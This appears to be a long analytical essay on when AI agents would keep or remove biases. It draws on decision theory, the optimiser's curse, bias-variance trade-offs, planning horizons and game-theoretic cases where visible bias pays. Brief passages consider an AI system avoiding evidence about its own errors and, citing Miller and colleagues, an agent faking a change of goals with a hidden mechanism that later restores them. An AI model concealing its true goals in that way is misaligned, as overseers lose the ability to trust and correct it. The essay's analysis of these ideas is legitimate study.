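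*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) describes lotteries that lead this cautious agent to refuse free evidence. The agent holds one of 100 tickets and can take a certain $1,000 or enter a lottery. The lottery pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on all the others. The agent values the lottery at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = $990.10, so it prefers the certain $1,000. Someone then offers to tell it whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the lottery gives a 10 in 11 chance of $2,000, which the agent values at (10/11)² × 2,000, or about $1,653, so it would switch to the lottery. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Looking therefore gives the agent the same results as entering the lottery, which it values at $9.90 less than the certain $1,000, so it would pay up to $9.90 not to look.

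An expected-utility maximiser doesn't have this problem, because it values the lottery at $1,090 and would have entered it from the start. The cautious agent could also avoid the problem if it could commit in advance to taking the certain $1,000 whatever it learned. Campbell-Moore and Salow assume that it can't commit in this way, and that it predicts its own later choices. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, discuss a similar conflict for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as an agent whose estimate of the chance of rain is no more precise than 30% to 60%.

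Some decision theorists see an aversion to free evidence as a sign that the theory permitting it is wrong. Whether they are right matters less for predicting what an agent will do. If developers build or train a system that weighs risk in Buchak's way, it may decline to examine its own errors even if her theory is wrong.

Neth's objection to Good applies even to agents that maximise expected utility. It drops the assumption that the agent is certain it will update correctly. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased either way. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large bet wins $2 or loses $10. If she sees the first toss land heads, she should put the chance of heads on the second toss at 2/3, which makes the small bet worth $0.33 and the large one −$2. But if she overreacts and puts the chance above 0.9, she will prefer the large bet. Let ε be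 the chance she gives to overreacting. Watching the first toss is then worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is above 1/7. In that case she should refuse to watch, because she can get $0 by not watching and not betting.

This exception is the most important one for biased agents because it drops the assumption that the agent lacks a certain kind of bias. An agent with a false belief but sound methods of learning has good reason to look at the evidence against that belief, but an agent that knows its methods are unreliable may have reason to avoid the same evidence, at least until it has repaired them. Neth notes that AI systems, like anything physical, can malfunction. An agent that has bad methods but is certain they are good will look at the evidence, and may do worse as a result.

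The way an agent receives evidence can also mislead it. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner says "rose or teal" if it is either, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. The listener can take a gamble that gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before the owner speaks, the gamble is worth (3 − 2 − 2)/3 = −0.33, so the listener should decline. But each statement leaves teal and one other colour, which makes the gamble look worth (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. A listener who takes the statements at face value will take the gamble whatever the owner says, and lose on average. Good's proof does not apply here because the possible answers overlap.

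A listener who knew the owner's habits could restore the guarantee by working out what each statement implies about the handkerchief. "Teal or ochre" would then mean ochre, and the listener would decline. An agent that learns from a selective source, such as a news feed that reports only failures, needs to correct for the selection in the same way. Otherwise, more true reports can make its decisions worse.

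### The optimiser's curse

Agents can make systematically poor choices even if each of their estimates is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate, without adjusting for uncertainty, should expect that option to turn out worse than estimated. This is because an option is more likely to be picked if its estimate happens to be too high. Something similar happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

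More options make the disappointment worse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, quotes a textbook case in which every option has a true value of 0 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 (a measure of how far results typically fall from the average). The highest of three estimates is too high by about 0.85 on average; with thirty options, the error rises to about 2. A more capable agent that considers more plans will therefore overestimate its chosen plan by more, unless its estimates also become more accurate or it corrects for the effect. One commenter on the post expected the curse to remain a serious problem even for a superintelligence, because the world will always be more complex than any model of it.

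The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007, they corrected the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for a gap between true values of 1, equal to the standard deviation of the errors. At that gap, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. At a gap of 3, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time.

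The curse makes the agent's choice worse only if correcting the estimates would change which option it picks. When every option is worth 0, the agent is disappointed on average, but it could not have chosen better.

Smith and Winkler's correction combines each estimate with a prior, which describes what the agent would expect an option to be worth before studying it. Suppose options of some kind are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and that both these values and the errors in the estimates follow the usual bell curve. The agent should then multiply each estimate by

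(prior variance) / (prior variance + error variance)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the agent estimates option A at 10, with an error of standard deviation 10, and option B at 4, with an error of standard deviation 1. The corrected values are

A: 10 × 25 / (25 + 100) = 2

B: 4 × 25 / (25 + 1) ≈ 3.85

An agent that trusts its raw estimates picks A, because the estimate for A is higher, and gives up about 1.85 on average. That estimate is so unreliable that the agent should mostly ignore it.

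If both estimates were equally reliable, the agent would multiply them by the same number and still pick A. Several commenters on the LessWrong post made this point, and one thought the correction usually leaves the choice unchanged. The correction can still affect other decisions, such as how much to budget for the project or whether to do nothing instead.

The result also depends on the prior. If true values have a standard deviation of 20 instead of 5, the same calculation gives A a value of 8 and B a value of about 3.99, so the agent was right to pick A. The two options are equally good when the standard deviation is about 8. To tell whether the agent is falling for the optimiser's curse, both an observer and the agent therefore need to know what such options are usually worth. The agent can learn this partly from how earlier choices turned out. It can also check the most promising option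 more thoroughly before committing, which is often easier than choosing a prior.

### Dutch books and money pumps

The optimistic gambler loses on average but might be lucky. In other cases, an agent's beliefs or preferences guarantee an opponent a profit. The opponent can use a Dutch book, such as the pair of rain tickets, to exploit the agent's credences, or a money pump to exploit circular preferences, like those of the traveller who keeps driving between Memphis, New York and Chicago. If the traveller will pay a penny for each move to a preferred city, someone who sells the moves gains three pennies per circuit and can repeat it.

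A system can have circular preferences even if each of its parts is consistent. Omohundro remarks that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between rational parts. Suppose three components vote on every move between cities. One ranks the cities Memphis, New York, Chicago, another ranks them New York, Chicago, Memphis, and the third ranks them Chicago, Memphis, New York. Two of the three prefer Memphis to New York, two prefer New York to Chicago, and two prefer Chicago to Memphis. The system would pay to move from Chicago to New York, then to Memphis, and then back to Chicago, although no component has an inconsistency to remove.

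Bostrom denies that such arguments give agents a strong general reason to remove every incoherence. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that has a policy of never betting, will not lose much through incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of making them coherent. The agent loses 20p if it buys both rain tickets. If it meets someone who could sell it both in one of every 10,000 decisions, its incoherence costs it an average of 0.002p per decision.

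Incoherent beliefs can also harm an agent without a bookmaker. The buyer of the rain tickets must be overestimating the probability of either rain or dry weather by at least 0.1, which could lead it to cancel a trip it should have taken. Like any estimation error, this harms the agent only if it changes a choice.

Omohundro's prediction that a self-improving system will deal with "all possible vulnerabilities" applies only if removing them doesn't take too many resources. With that condition, his view is close to Bostrom's, and they disagree mostly about how often an agent will meet someone who can exploit it. Omohundro's expectation is more plausible for a system that trades against skilled opponents, or that millions of people can test for weaknesses. A trick that works on one copy of a program will probably work on the others, and a money pump can run many times before anyone notices.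 Bostrom's expectation is more plausible for an agent that does a limited job among people who want it to succeed. Most agents also have many possible vulnerabilities that nobody would profit from exploiting, so an agent could consider them all and still leave most of them unfixed.

Removing every incoherence would not be enough to protect an agent. Like the coin pessimist, the optimistic gambler has consistent credences, so no Dutch book is possible against it. But an opponent who offers it a hundred gambles with a true chance of 0.36 will win about 2,800 from it on average, and will almost certainly come out ahead. Guaranteed losses have a special place in the theory of rational choice, but an agent that wants to keep its money should be about as worried by an almost guaranteed one. Dutch book arguments therefore cover only some of the biases a clever opponent could exploit.

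An agent need not become coherent even when an opponent can exploit its incoherence. Completeness, one of the four conditions that Bales lists for the expected utility theorem, illustrates this. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea, and adding £10 to either doesn't give it one. It holds a ticket to the mountains and £10. It agrees to swap both for a ticket to the sea, because it doesn't prefer what it has. It then swaps the sea ticket for a mountain ticket, for the same reason. It has lost £10, although neither swap went against its preferences.

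The agent could prevent this by deciding exactly how much it values each holiday, as the expected utility theorem requires. Or it could follow a rule of never accepting something worse than what it has already given up. At the last step, it would remember giving up the mountains and £10, and refuse the mountains alone. Its preferences would still be incomplete, but nobody could exploit it this way again. The exploitation gives the agent a reason to change its behaviour, but its existing preferences do not determine which change to make.

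The same is true of the other cases. An agent with circular preferences could refuse to pay for a swap that takes it back to where it started. The optimistic gambler could refuse bets from anyone who seems keen to make them, since the offer is evidence that the bet is bad. Pettigrew makes a related point about Good's theorem. When an agent doesn't know which decision it will face, the theorem holds only if the agent also learns from which decision it ends up facing. A gambler that did so would avoid the opponent's bets while remaining just as optimistic about all the others.

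Bales's conclusion that exploitation pushes advanced systems only towards approximate coherence fits these cases well. If we find that a bias causes an agent large losses, we can expect the agent to look for a way to stop them, but it may find one that leaves the bias in place.

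## Weighing the gain against the cost of correction

A bias that makes an agent less successful is worth correcting only if the agent gains more from the correction than it gives up. Let N be the number of decisions the agent still expects to make, s the share of them that the bias changes, and L the average loss on each changed decision. The agent has reason to correct the bias if

N × s × L > C + B + R

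where C is the cost of finding and fixing the bias, B is any benefit the agent would lose along with it, and R is the expected loss from a botched change. All of these are in units of the agent's own utility, and the agent has to estimate them.

Suppose an agent expects to make 1,000 more decisions, and its bias changes one in ten of them at a loss of 20 each. Correcting the bias would gain the agent 1,000 × 0.1 × 20 = 2,000. If correction costs 500 and B and R are zero, the agent should make the correction. If the bias changes only one decision in fifty, the gain is 400 and the agent should leave the bias alone. The break-even point is one decision in forty.

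The optimistic gambler described earlier, who overstates its chances by 0.15, loses an average of 2.25 per gamble. At a cost of 500, correction is worthwhile if the gambler expects to take at least 223 more gambles. With a bias of 0.3, it loses an average of 9 per gamble, and 56 gambles are enough.

Omohundro expects N to be large, because an agent's changes to itself last. Copying the agent can make N larger still. Griffiths (2020) points out in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that engineers can transfer what one AI system has learned directly to another, which nobody can do with human brains. If a thousand copies of an agent each make 1,000 decisions, a bias that changes one in fifty loses them 400,000 in total, and a single fix might work for all of them. But an individual copy has reason to make that fix only if its goal counts the other copies' results. For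 an assistant that cares only about its present conversation, N is small, even if it is large for the developers.

Some corrections use resources at every decision. Suppose the bias comes from a quick shortcut, and the unbiased method needs extra computing worth 3 units each time. If the shortcut changes one decision in ten, at a loss of 20 units, it loses 2 units per decision on average, which is less than the 3 it saves. Switching would therefore leave the agent 1 unit worse off per decision on average, however many decisions it makes. A long future is a strong reason to fix a false belief, which the agent can do once, but not to give up a shortcut that saves more than it loses.

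The agent would do better still if it used the slow method only where the shortcut fails. If it could identify those hundred decisions in every thousand without effort, it would give up 300 to gain 2,000. In practice, identifying them also takes effort.

### Shortcuts that save effort

Psychologists have studied this trade-off in people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose explaining human thinking as the best use of limited time and computing power. They model a person as using the heuristic, or simple rule of thumb, with the highest value of

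expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking

where the cost includes whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 might choose the second of seven gambles because all of its payoffs are between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the other five. One of those may be better, but the person has saved the effort of checking.

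A less obvious example is probability matching. People who choose repeatedly between two options with random rewards often choose each about as often as it pays off, instead of settling on the better one. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model in which an agent decides by running mental simulations, and an agent that runs only one simulation per choice does the same. In the model, running one simulation maximizes the agent's rate of reward as long as taking an action takes at most three times as long as simulating it.

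Suppose an agent chooses between two options by running simulations. Each simulation takes a second and indicates the better option 70% of the time, and each right choice earns a point. Running three simulations and following the majority raises the success rate to 78.4%. If carrying out each choice takes two seconds, the agent earns about 840 points an hour with one simulation per choice and about 564 with three, because the extra simulations leave time for fewer choices. If carrying out each choice takes a minute, the agent earns about 41 points an hour with one simulation and about 45 with three, so it should think for longer.

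The same approach may explain anchoring, the tendency for people's numerical estimates to stay too close to their first guess. Lieder and Griffiths report that many anchoring effects are consistent with people adjusting the guess until further adjustment is no longer worth the time. The final estimate is still biased, but removing the bias would take more time than the extra accuracy is worth.

It is uncertain how closely people approach the best trade-off. In research on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time, but their choices of what to think about matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. In simple perceptual tasks, people gather more evidence than they should before deciding. A weakness of resource rationality is that researchers can respond to a wrong prediction by revising their assumptions about the mind's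 limits, and with enough revisions, almost any bias might look efficient. Lieder and Griffiths present the method as a tool for modeling the mind, not as a new standard for judging it.

In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, learning and development have usually found the heuristic already, so people don't have to work out these trade-offs for themselves. Training could likewise find heuristics for an AI system, which could then inherit shortcuts that suited the computer it trained on. Lieder and Griffiths note that a large enough change in a mind's resources may mean redoing the analysis. A system that moves to faster hardware would also have reason to reconsider its shortcuts.

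### Biases that improve accuracy

Sometimes an agent should keep a bias even if correction is free, because its estimates would get worse without it. A common measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Here "bias" means statistical bias, the amount by which the estimates are too high or too low on average. Variance measures how widely they scatter around their own average.

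Suppose the true value is 1, and the agent makes one observation that is right on average but has a variance of 4. If it uses the observation as its estimate, the bias is 0 and the mean squared error is 4. If it halves the observation, its estimate is 0.5 on average, so the bias is −0.5 and the squared bias is 0.25. Halving also divides the variance by four, to 1. The mean squared error is then 1.25, less than a third of the unbiased estimate's. For an agent whose goal is to keep mean squared error low, the bias is not a goal-relative error.

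Halving works here because the true value is close to zero compared with the noise. If the true value were 10, halving would produce a mean squared error of 25 + 1 = 26, compared with 4 without halving. The agent doesn't know the true value, so it needs some other reason to expect a small one before halving is justified. The correction for the optimiser's curse, which also shrinks unreliable estimates, depends on prior knowledge too.

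More data removes the advantage of halving the estimate. If the true value is 1 and the agent averages n observations, the unbiased estimate has an error of 4/n and the halved one has an error of 0.25 + 1/n. These are equal at 12 observations. At 100, the errors are 0.04 and 0.26, so halving makes the estimate worse. The agent could do better by changing the multiplier as it learns. The best multiplier is 0.2 for one observation, 0.75 for 12 and 0.96 for 100, so an agent that kept adjusting it would gradually lose almost all of its bias.

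Waters and Honenberger trace this trade-off in machine learning to work by Geman and colleagues. Developers often accept some bias to reduce variance, for instance by limiting a model's size or stopping its training early. According to Waters and Honenberger, this is most useful when data are scarce or noisy, or when the system will be used in conditions unlike those it was trained in. They also say that a bias chosen without good reason may add more error than it removes, and that a model with less bias and no more variance would generally be preferable.

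Learning also requires inductive bias, which Griffiths defines as anything, other than the data, that influences a learner's conclusion. Suppose a learner must use three yes-or-no features to predict which mushrooms are safe. These features distinguish eight kinds of mushroom, and the learner knows whether five of them are safe. Each of the other three could be safe or poisonous, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules fit what it knows. For any unseen kind, four of these rules predict that it is safe and four that it is poisonous. Even after the learner has seen seven kinds, two rules remain, and they give opposite predictions for the last one.

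The data alone can't settle the question, so the learner must favour some rules over others, perhaps because they are simpler or resemble rules that worked before. Waters and Honenberger credit this argument to the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell. They caution that one of the rules that fit the data will be wrong about every new case, and a learner that favours it may do worse than one that makes no prediction. An agent may therefore have good reason to replace an inductive bias, but it could not generalise if it removed them all.

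The less data a learner can get, the stronger its inductive bias must be. A gazelle has to run soon after birth, so it can't learn by falling thousands of times. Griffiths contrasts this with the language model GPT-3, which was trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly what a person would produce by speaking continuously for more than 5,000 years. For machines, collecting more data has often worked better than designing good inductive biases, which AI researchers call the "bitter lesson".

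### Planning less far ahead

Short-sighted planning can reduce errors much as halving an estimate can. An agent with discount factor γ multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value at 0.99 and about 0.1% at 0.5. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separated the discount factor used to score an agent's results from the one it plans with. They then tested whether an agent scored at 0.99 should also plan at 0.99.

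Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions in each state. For every problem, the agent received 5, 10, 20 or 50 records, each covering ten random actions. It used them to estimate what each action led to and how much reward it brought, then calculated the best plan for that estimated model at planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The researchers scored each plan in the true problem and repeated the process with 1,000 data sets of each size.

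The best planning discount factor averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, well below 0.99, at every data size, and it rose as the agent received more data. The agent always found the best plan for its model, so the problem was errors in the model, not a shortage of computing time. An agent with little data will find plans that look excellent only because of chance features of that data, and a longer horizon increases the number of such plans. If the agent considers only the next reward, just one plan can be best (barring ties), whatever its actions lead to. Jiang and colleagues proved that lengthening the horizon never reduces the number of plans that could be best under some model. In problems of this size, a long enough horizon raises that number to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans.

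In a further experiment, the agent had an accurate simulator for a problem too large to solve exactly. It simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most, but the best depth rose with the number of simulations, so in this case more computing power did justify looking further ahead.

Later work also suggests that a shorter planning horizon can give better results. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites several studies in which a lower discount factor improved results when data were limited or calculations were approximate. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) analyses the loss from a short horizon in terms of bias and variance. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner with a learned model of its surroundings on four control tasks, and the best horizon on each was between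 6 and 14 steps. When the planner looked 20 steps ahead instead of its usual 6, its results on three of the tasks fell by 8.8% to 85.8%, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

A long planning horizon does harm only if the model is wrong about something that affects the agent's choices. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested this by adding noise to different parts of a planner's model. Noise in a relevant part did more harm the further ahead the planner looked, while noise in an irrelevant part did no harm at any depth. In one comparison, the planner whose model had the largest total error still reached its goal 70% of the time, but one whose model had nearly the smallest reached it only 4% of the time. An agent that shortens its horizon because its model is inaccurate overall may therefore give up foresight without gaining anything.

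An agent could choose its horizon by testing it. Jiang and colleagues did this by splitting the data into three parts, making plans from two of them and checking the plans against the third. At each data size, this did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor, though no single fixed value was best at every size. An agent that tests itself this way would look further ahead as its model improved, without anyone telling it to. An agent whose goal covers only the next few steps would have no such reason to change, because its short-sightedness would be part of its goal rather than its method.

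### Whether more computing power would make shortcuts unnecessary

If agents keep shortcuts because thinking takes a lot of time and computation, reducing those demands should remove the shortcuts. Much of the case for this objection comes from Griffiths, who attributes many features of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication that machines need not share. People break problems into subgoals, for example, but a machine with enough computing power could plan all the way to the final goal. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred routines and use about 50 moves. Researchers have computed the shortest solution from every starting position, and none needs more than 20 moves.

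Omohundro similarly conjectures, in his slides *minds making minds* (2011), that self-improving systems will converge on good approximations to the best rational mind for their computing resources. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), he adds that as resources grow, designs progress from simple reactions through learning and deliberation to full rationality.

But the same work also offers a reply, because it shows how much computation full rationality requires. If an agent can receive S different inputs and take A different actions at each step, a straightforward calculation of the best action over N steps takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ operations. With two inputs and two actions, that is about 10 million operations for ten steps and 22 trillion for twenty. If one computer can just manage ten steps, a computer a million times faster could manage nineteen. With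 ten inputs and ten actions, the same speedup would add fewer than three steps.

Opponents can make the problem harder too. Omohundro's example is a missile-defence system that must decide which incoming missiles to intercept. With ten missiles there are 1,024 possible combinations of targets, and with twenty there are more than a million. If the attacker sends twenty missiles instead of ten, a defender that checks every combination needs about a thousand times as much computing power to decide in the same amount of time.

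Good algorithms avoid checking every possibility, so these figures overstate the difficulty, but they do show why the size of the task matters. The Rubik's cube puzzle doesn't get bigger as computers get faster, so the objection is convincing for tasks of fixed size. It is much weaker for running a company or doing research, where a more capable agent can take on larger projects and consider more of their consequences. People may also give the agent harder work once its current work becomes easy.

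Even without harder problems, the agent may have other uses for its computing power. In the earlier example, correcting a bias that changed one decision in fifty would have gained 400 at a cost of 500. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to 5 and the agent should correct the bias. But if the agent could now earn a hundred times as much from each calculation elsewhere, correcting the bias would still cost it 500 in lost opportunities.

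More computing power also can't replace missing data. In the first experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the agent already planned perfectly, so a faster computer would not have lengthened its best planning horizon. Griffiths mentions cases where data remain scarce even for machines, such as cosmology and software that must adapt quickly to a new user.

### Which biases should fade as agents become more capable

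False beliefs that affect frequent decisions should be among the first biases an agent removes. A more capable agent can usually find and correct them with fewer resources, and it may also lose more by keeping them if people trust it with larger decisions. Suppose a false belief changes one in fifty of an agent's 1,000 decisions, and correcting it takes 500 units of resources. Correction is then worthwhile if the average loss per changed decision is more than 25 units. False beliefs that almost never change a decision could last much longer, because the agent may never look for them, especially if every search takes resources from more profitable work.

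Shortcuts should disappear from fixed-size tasks sooner than from open-ended ones. On an open-ended task, an agent is more likely to replace a crude shortcut with a better one than to stop using shortcuts. For example, a planner that used to ignore everything after the tenth step might now ignore everything after the nineteenth. Its choices would be better but still biased against plans whose benefits come later.

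Biases that protect an agent from noise should fade only where the agent collects more relevant data. A shopping site's recommendation system can learn from millions of purchases, so it should gradually rely less on its initial assumptions about popular products. It would still need strong assumptions about a product that went on sale this morning. If customers' tastes keep changing, old purchases become less informative, and the system may need assumptions about popular products indefinitely too.

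Someone testing an agent can vary its computing power and data separately. If a bias shrinks when the agent gets more computing power but the same data, it was probably a shortcut. If it shrinks only when the agent gets more data, it was probably either a false belief that the data corrected or a guard against noise. A bias that shrinks in neither case may be part of the agent's goal or a faulty method.

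## Checking whether the bias benefits the agent

Correcting a bias may also remove a benefit the agent gets from it, which the decision rule above counts as B. For example, the bias may be a shortcut that saves effort, or other agents may treat the agent better because they know it is biased.

### A bias that a rival can see

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product. Each decides how much to make, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If A makes x and B makes y, A earns x(12 − x − y), which is highest when x = (12 − y)/2. When both firms follow this rule, each makes 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

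Now suppose A overestimates demand by 3. It thinks the price will be 15 minus total output, so it makes (15 − y)/2, where y is B's output. If B knows this, it expects A to produce a lot and cuts its own output. A makes 6, B makes 3, and the price falls to 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9. If B doesn't know, it still makes 4, and A makes 5.5. The price is then 2.5 and A earns only 13.75. Without the bias, A would earn 16, so correcting it would reduce A's earnings by 2 per round if B can see the bias and raise them by 2.25 if B can't.

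Whether the bias benefits A also depends on its size and direction. If A visibly overestimates demand by e, it earns 16 + 4e/3 − 2e²/9. These earnings peak at e = 3, return to the unbiased level of 16 at e = 6, and keep falling after that. If A visibly underestimates demand by 3, B expands its output to 5 and A earns only 10.

B can gain from a visible bias too. The table gives A's profit in each case.

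| | B is accurate | B overestimates by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A is accurate | 16 | 9 |
| A overestimates by 3 | 18 | 10 |

Each firm earns more with the bias, whatever the other does, so neither would gain by correcting its bias alone. Both would gain by correcting their biases together, because each earns 10 when both have the bias and 16 when neither does. A's bias serves A's goal of making money, mostly at B's expense, and customers benefit from the lower price.

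### How general the result is

Economists have often argued that competition drives out firms that don't maximise profit, much as Omohundro expects it to push agents towards rationality. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, reached the opposite conclusion for agents that can observe each other's preferences. They considered families of distortions whose degree can be positive, negative or zero, such as the range from spite through indifference to altruism, or from underconfidence to overconfidence.

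"What to Maximize if You Must" proves that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some nonzero degree of distortion raises a player's true payoff, provided the other player is undistorted. It also proves that if more successful types spread at the expense of less successful ones, the population doesn't settle at zero distortion.

The proof separates two effects of a small bias. If π is A's profit, then

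dπ/de = (∂π/∂x)(dx/de) + (∂π/∂y)(dy/de)

The first term is the effect of the change in A's own output. It is zero when e is zero, because an unbiased firm has already chosen its most profitable output, so a tiny change in output barely affects its profit. The second term is the effect of B's reaction. In the example, each extra unit B makes lowers A's profit by 4, and B cuts its output by a third of a unit for each unit of bias, so the term is −4 × −1/3 = 4/3. A bias of 0.3 lowers A's profit by about 0.02 if B can't see it, but raises it by 0.38 if B can.

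The theorem has several conditions. Payoffs must be smooth, and the players must choose from a continuous range of actions and end up inside it, not at its ends. In a game with only a few options, a small bias may not change anyone's choice. The equilibrium, a set of choices that no player wants to change alone, must also be locally unique. Games that repeat forever usually have many equilibria, and the theory then makes no clear prediction. The word "almost" excludes special cases, such as firms whose output doesn't affect each other's prices.

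Whether a bias benefits an agent most often depends on whether others can observe it. Heifetz and colleagues cite several models in which unbiased agents do best when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences. But they also showed that, in a market much like the one above, bias persists even if each firm gets only a noisy signal of the other's bias. They report similar results if firms can't observe each other's preferences in some of their interactions.

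However, the benefit may be tiny. If B sees A's bias in only one round in ten, and otherwise assumes that A is accurate, an overestimate of 3 earns A about 14.2 on average, which is less than it would earn with no bias. The best overestimate is then about 0.27, and it gains A less than 0.02 per round. The theorem still holds, but almost any other use for accurate estimates would outweigh a benefit that small.

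Heifetz and colleagues also give a formula for the bias that selection produces in markets of this kind. The formula is for products that are imperfect substitutes, but in the limiting case where the products are identical, as they are here, it gives an overestimate of 2.4 for both firms, and each earns 11.52. Competition therefore leaves both firms biased, and both earn less than they would if neither were biased.

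The theorem shows that some degree of distortion would benefit an agent, but not that the agent's actual bias does. To predict from the theorem that an agent will keep a bias, an observer needs to know who can see the bias, how they react to it, and whether it is roughly the right size.

### Threats and promises

A benefits because B believes that A will make 6. Once B has settled on making 3, A could earn more, 20.25, by making 4.5. So if A were accurate and promised to make 6, B would have no reason to believe the promise. The overestimate makes the promise credible because a firm that expects higher demand wants to make 6.

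Omohundro similarly suggests that an agent might add a taste for revenge to its own utility function and reveal it to an opponent. Suppose the opponent would gain 10 units of resources from a raid and the agent would lose 30. If the agent retaliated, it would lose another 5 and the opponent would lose 20. An agent that cares only about its resources won't retaliate, because that would add to its losses. The opponent can work this out, so it raids. If the opponent can see that the agent values revenge at more than 5, it expects to lose 10 overall from a raid and stays away. The agent has to retaliate only if the opponent misjudges it and raids anyway, and then the agent loses 35 instead of 30.

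This changes what the agent wants rather than what it believes. Revenge that harms the agent is no longer a mistake under the new goal, but the agent adopts that goal to serve its old one. In a friendlier example from Bostrom, an agent that might miss good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side could make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop these ideas into a general argument. They accept that becoming rational helps an agent with almost any goal, except when others know the agent is rational and treat it worse for that reason. They expect an agent to change its goals mainly when it believes the change would serve its present goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals.

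In a simple negotiation, two agents can share $100 if they agree on how to split it, and otherwise get nothing. An agent that visibly hates getting less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. Two such agents will get nothing, because they can't both have $80. As in the market, a distortion that benefits one agent can be very harmful when every agent has it.

Miller and colleagues expect the pressure on an agent to change its goals to depend on its surroundings. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no need to impress them and can keep its original goals. An agent with a few powerful neighbours would probably make some changes. In extreme competition, they argue, agents would give up almost everything they originally wanted. In their thought experiment, agents meet in pairs every day, and an agent gains more resources the more weight its goals place on influencing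 others, for example by being a trustworthy ally. If a slight disadvantage is fatal, each agent has to match the others, and the weight on its original goals shrinks towards zero.

That last argument requires very harsh conditions. All the agents must have the same technology, survival must depend on tiny differences, and the agents must fail to agree on a limit. They must also be able to read each other's goals, which is hard with current AI systems because even a complete record of a system's behaviour doesn't establish what it wants. The more modest claim, that an agent sometimes gains by visibly wanting something different, requires only one opponent who can see the difference.

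### When ignorance helps

Visible ignorance can benefit an agent for the same reason as a visible bias. Miller and colleagues describe an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one. If it can't tell which kind it faces, it will raid only the surrounding fields. Suppose the agent loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 10 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows that the agent never lies, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals a weak castle and it loses 50 on average. An agent known to lie can't convince the attacker of anything, so the attacker always raids the fields and the agent loses 10.

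Miller and colleagues use this example to show that honesty can be a disadvantage. But an honest agent could also limit its loss to 10 if the attacker knew the agent had never inspected the castle, because the attacker would then learn nothing from the agent's silence. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows.

Firm A is in a similar position. If it reads an accurate market survey and B knows it has, A's profit falls from 18 to 16. But A wouldn't refuse the survey for this reason, because it expects the survey to confirm its estimate. A bias can therefore benefit an agent without the agent knowing it, and the agent may make itself worse off by correcting the bias.

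### Whether direct commitment makes the bias unnecessary

A firm that can make binding promises doesn't need to overestimate demand to make its rival cut output. If A signs an enforceable contract to deliver 6 units, and B sees it, B will cut its output to 3 and A will earn 18 with accurate beliefs. A firm with accurate beliefs can also choose a contract size that suits demand. Suppose demand collapses, so that the price is 4 minus total output. If A still visibly overestimates demand by 3, it makes 3.33 units and earns about 1.11, which is less than the 1.78 it would earn with no bias. An accurate firm could sign a contract for 2 units and earn 2. It would also avoid mistakes in decisions that don't involve B, such as how large a factory to build.

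A could also delegate the decision. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to representatives, so in almost every game a player gains by appointing someone whose preferences differ from its own. A's owner, knowing that demand is 12, could hire a manager who is known to believe it is 15. An AI agent might similarly let a modified copy of itself negotiate while it keeps accurate beliefs for everything else.

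Both methods depend on others being able to check them, and so does the bias. Software agents may have an advantage because they could show others their code or let a trusted program inspect it, but they may also be easier to change in secret. Miller and colleagues note that an agent gains most if it convinces others that its goals have changed when they haven't, perhaps by hiding a mechanism that later restores the old goals. Other agents will be suspicious because they know this.

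The same problem weakens the case for keeping a strategic bias. If A could quietly correct its estimate after B had settled on 3, it would do so and earn 20.25. B would foresee this and refuse to cut its output. The bias helps A only if A can't remove it or B would notice the removal in time to respond. An agent that can freely rewrite its own reasoning therefore gains little from such a bias unless it visibly gives up the ability to correct it. If it can do that, it can probably commit to the action directly, which has fewer side effects. A visible bias is most likely to last in an agent that can't make credible promises or easily change itself.

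### Overconfidence as motivation

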